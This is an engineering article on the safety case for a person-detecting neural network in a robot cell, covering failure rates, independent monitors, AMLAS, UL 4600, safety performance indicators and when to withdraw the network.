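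| Arrangement | Dangerous failures per hour | Multiple of the limit | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2,000 | 3 weeks |
| With one monitor | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 7 months |
| With a second, fully independent monitor | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 6 years |
| With four fully independent monitors | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.2 | 570 years |

The last two rows assume that the monitors fail independently, which is doubtful if they use similar images. Suppose that nine in ten misses are easy to catch, and the tenth is a person crouching behind a trolley, whom no camera-based monitor detects. Each monitor catches 90% of misses when tested alone, but the second catches nothing that the first let through. The cell stays at 200 times the limit however many camera-based monitors the team adds.

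To measure what the second monitor contributes, testers need cases that both the network and the first monitor missed. These occur once in 100,000 approaches, or once in 5,000 hours. By the rule for failure-free testing, the second monitor has to catch 29 of them in a row to show that it catches at least 90%. Collecting that many cases from this cell would take more than 16 years. Even then, a monitor that catches exactly 90% would probably fail, because its chance of catching all 29 is below 5%.

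The team could instead test the whole arrangement against the limit, which would require 60 million approaches without a miss. If actors walked up to the arm every 30 seconds, one test cell would need 57 years to finish.

### Going back to the data and the requirements

AMLAS is a University of York method for building the safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. If no model meets the requirements, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) tells developers to go back to the data, the requirements or both. In one of its examples, a model fails more often in bright sunlight, so the developers collect more sunlit images.

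The robot cell's team should do this at least once. If most of the people the network misses wear reflective coats, training on a few thousand new images might remove most of the misses. But even a tenfold improvement would leave the network at 200 times the limit.

AMLAS does not let developers relax the requirements when they go back to them, because the process starts from a safety requirement that comes out of the hazard analysis and does not depend on the technology. Developers translate it into technical requirements for the model, which they have to validate against the original. The limit of 10⁻⁶ therefore stands unless something about the cell changes. Hawkins and colleagues mention one such change. If components without machine learning provide redundancy, developers may have less to demonstrate about the learned component.

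Developers can repeat the stages many times, and AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. The engineers responsible for the whole cell must decide whether to omit that component, so they should decide in advance how many rounds to allow.

### Four options, in order

The team considers the options in order of how much of the network's original role they preserve.

**Narrow the operating domain.** If people approached only once in ten hours, the network and a single monitor would together fail at

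$$0.1 \times 10^{-4} \times 0.1 = 10^{-6} \text{ per hour},$$

exactly the limit, with nothing left for the brakes. Testing would become practical too, with 300,000 staged approaches taking about three and a half months. But somebody has to enforce the rule. A locked gate would do so, and a switch on the gate could cut the power whenever it opens, which would make the camera unnecessary.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, deals with the same problem. According to the scope reproduced in GlobalSpec's *UL Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), developers may exclude difficult conditions from the operating domain, but they must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. If a car's domain excludes snow, its safety case has to show that the car can stop in its lane when it meets snow that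 nobody forecast, and that such stops will be rare enough where it operates. Similarly, a cell whose domain excludes visitors needs a way to handle a visitor who walks in anyway. This factory has visitors every day and needs 20 approaches an hour, so the team rejects the option.

If the architecture were changed to use a slower arm, the risk assessment might require only SIL 1, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. The network's failure rate would still be 200 times this limit on its own, and twice the limit with two fully independent monitors.

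A pressure mat rated for SIL 2 could meet the original limit without the network, provided the rest of the chain stayed within it. A cheaper mat that missed one person in 2,000 would be enough alongside the network if the two failed independently. But the safety argument would then depend on the network missing only one person in 10,000, a rate nobody can support for a changing population of visitors. The team decides that a better sensor costs less than trying to make that argument.

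**The network can move to a lesser role.** A conventional laser scanner stops the arm whenever anything enters the area it monitors. If the scanner's dangerous failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, that leaves 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the controller and the brakes. The network only slows the arm when it detects a person further away, which reduces wear on the brakes.

The installers must position the scanner's protective zone for an arm at full speed. At twice the speed, the arm needs four times the distance to stop. If the installers shrink the zone because the network usually slows the arm in time, the protective stop depends on the network again.

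This role is at usage level C, where the table in TR 5469 gives no way to use Class III techniques. The team therefore has to record its reason for departing from the table, which is that the scanner provides enough protection at full speed for every approach, whatever the network does. The arm will still stop for drifting cardboard, so the factory also gives up the benefit it originally wanted.

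**Dropping the network** is the right choice if even the lesser role causes trouble. For example, workers might take the slowing arm as a sign that it is safe to step in. But the factory would then stop collecting evidence about how well the network detects people.

| Option | What the safety argument leaves unclaimed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the domain | Protection by the network for people and conditions outside the domain | Rejected |
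| Change the architecture | Any risk reduction or independence that the team has not demonstrated | Rejected |
| Lesser role behind a scanner | All risk reduction by the network | Chosen |
| Drop the network | All risk reduction by the network, which is no longer there | Held in reserve |

### The same choice for hydrogen leaks

Flehmig and colleagues gave their AI system a lesser role from the start. In their design for hydrogen-fuelled ships, which they assign to usage level D, the conventional shutdown must reach the required safety integrity by itself. The AI forecast may recommend extra ventilation or slower refuelling, but it never carries out an action. They argue that data-driven models cannot reach the very low failure rates that safety functions need, and that test scores cannot replace evidence from operation. The hybrid ACAS Xu design suggests that the first claim is too broad,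 but their results support keeping this model out of the shutdown.

The system estimated small and moderate leaks well but severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram per second, which were rare in its training data. The forecast uses that estimate, so it would understate the danger when the leak is worst. The forecast's average error was 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen with estimated leak rates and 1.8 with the true rates. Hydrogen can burn at concentrations as low as 4%. The errors near that threshold may be smaller, because the average includes much higher concentrations, but an engineer could not base a shutdown on this forecast. The error does not affect the actual shutdown, which responds to measured gas.

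Other weaknesses would matter if anyone later claimed risk reduction for the forecast. The data came from 32 tests, ten of them simulated, in a channel 5.8 metres long. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model cannot be transferred directly to a ship's tank room. Two of the safeguards in their design, a check on incoming data and a monitor for the AI, still need concrete implementation. The forecast also uses copies of the shutdown's sensor readings, so operators cannot treat it as an independent check on those sensors.

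### The decision record

Whoever reconsiders the decision in two years may never have met the people who made it, and so will need enough detail to tell which of the original reasons still apply.

| Entry | Robot cell |
|---|---|
| Excluded role | Deciding when to stop the arm (usage level A1) |
| Required properties | Detects anyone who may approach, with at most one miss in 20 million approaches |
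| Operating domain | 20 approaches an hour, including visitors |
| Methods tried | Failure-free testing: 60 million approaches, and nobody can describe the population to sample. Formal proof: covers only small changes to known images |
| Mitigations rejected | One monitor: 200 times the limit. Two monitors: 20 times at best, and nobody has shown independence. Human guard: cannot react within 0.6 seconds |
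| Replacement | Laser scanner, positioned for an arm at full speed |
| Permitted role and claim | Slowing the arm early, with a claimed risk reduction factor of 1 |
| Review | In 12 months, or earlier if an entry above changes |

The reasons for rejecting a mitigation are more useful than the verdict because they show which rejections could be reversed. A human guard rejected as too slow will still be too slow next year, but a mitigation rejected because nobody had demonstrated its independence could be reconsidered if somebody does. The record should also distinguish safeguards that exist from those that are only planned, and name the person who can change the decision.

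AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, provides a model for the technical part. It requires a development log that justifies the main choices made in training, and a verification log that describes the tests and how the team kept the test data away from the developers. Without the verification log, a later team could not tell whether the rate of one miss in 10,000 was measured on images the developers had already used to improve the network.

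A team can also overlook a risk. In its project for Hitachi, Fraunhofer IKS started with a list of general AI risk factors, analysed how each would affect the robot, and defined countermeasures for those that remained. A record organised this way makes gaps easier to find.

### Evidence that would reopen the decision

The decision is worth reopening when an entry in the record is no longer true. The role may have become easier, for instance because the factory no longer admits visitors and people now approach once a day. Or researchers may have found a way to specify what counts as a person in an image, so that a formal proof could cover more than small changes to known images.

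A long record of use could also reopen the decision, through the proven-in-use route of IEC 61508. Flehmig and colleagues consider it an open question whether engineers can apply that route directly to AI. For the camera network, the hardest part would probably be comparing the old and new conditions of use.

The network's lesser role can provide the documented conditions of use and the failure history. The scanner registers everything that enters, so the team can log each entry that the network failed to report and remove those that were only cardboard. One cell produces about 175,000 approaches a year, so a hundred cells would reach 60 million in about three and a half years. The network must not change or miss anyone in that time. Even then, the result would apply only to factories whose workers and visitors resemble those in the record.

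### When to withdraw a technique already in service

Suppose another factory chose the first option. Only trained employees in marked vests enter its cell, about once every ten hours, and the network and its monitor do stop the arm. The factory needs to know when it should no longer rely on them.

UL 4600 requires developers to keep checking their safety case with safety performance indicators. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an indicator as a measured value with a threshold, tied to a specific claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a claim can also be false without any indicator crossing its threshold.

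| Indicator for the closed cell | Threshold | Why a breach matters |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches per hour | 0.1 | The failure rate rises in proportion, although the network is unchanged |
| People inside without the marked vest | 0 | The tests did not cover them |
| Drills in which the network and the monitor both miss the person | 0 | The claimed failure rate, and perhaps the independence, is in doubt |
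| People within reach of the moving arm | 0 in a single cell | The safety function has failed |

The first three can warn of a problem before anyone is hurt. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires some indicators of this kind because developers may not rely solely on indicators of past events such as accidents. The third resembles an indicator that Koopman (2021) lists for automated vehicles, the rate at which several sensors fail together.

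The last threshold depends on how many cells are in service. A cell that just meets the limit averages one dangerous failure in 114 years, so the chance of one in its first year is below 1%. Among 100 such cells, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 58%. Koopman and Kane make the same point about a fleet of cars that is allowed one incident per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one allowed, or it may be part of a trend.

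The team still has to investigate each failure. All 100 cells run the same network, so if one misses a worker because of a new vest, the others will probably miss workers in that vest too. A repeatable cause like this justifies withdrawing the network everywhere, even if the fleet is still within its budget.

Ratiu and colleagues describe responses ranging from driving more slowly, to restricting the operating domain, to grounding the whole fleet. The time available to respond depends on the size of the fleet and the increase in risk. If 100 cells operate at 100 times the limit, together they will have a dangerous failure about every 100 hours, so a monthly safety meeting would come too late. Factories can withdraw the network within hours only if they have a tested replacement ready, such as a scanner that is already installed.

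The indicators can also be inadequate. If a person gets within reach of the moving arm and none of the other indicators gave a warning, Ratiu and colleagues would treat this as evidence that the set is insufficient. The factory should then stop relying on the network until it understands what the indicators missed.

Developers have considerable freedom to choose thresholds. UL says its standard UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable risk levels. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds that whoever writes the safety case has to define what "safe" means. A team should therefore fix its thresholds before the technique enters service, because afterwards it will have more reason to raise one to keep production running.

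### Why a better benchmark score is not enough

Suppose a new version of the camera network makes a tenth as many errors on a public benchmark. If the whole improvement carried over to the open factory, the network would still be at 200 times the limit. The improvement might not carry over, because the benchmark contains none of the factory's visitors.

A single score can also hide the kind of error that matters. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. The detector must find a sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of images, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They translate these requirements into a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a common benchmark score, but developers must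 justify that this value satisfies all three. Another detector could have the same score but miss more signs and raise fewer false alarms. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), a draft of UL 4600 required the evidence for a perception system to include at least its rates of missed objects and false detections.

It is also hard to work out from a per-image score how often a detector will miss a sign throughout an approach. If a detector finds a sign in 95% of images and its errors are independent, it will miss the sign in ten consecutive images about once in 10 trillion times. But consecutive images show the same sign in much the same light, so whatever hides the sign in one image will often hide it in the next. The real rate could be far higher, and the benchmark score does not measure it.

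A better score from a new version is a good reason to bring the review forward, because that version may pass tests that the old one failed. But the score alone does not require a factory to withdraw an older network whose indicators are all within their thresholds. At the next review, the team should consider whether the comparison has changed what counts as tolerable risk, because the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 ties tolerable risk to the current state of the art.
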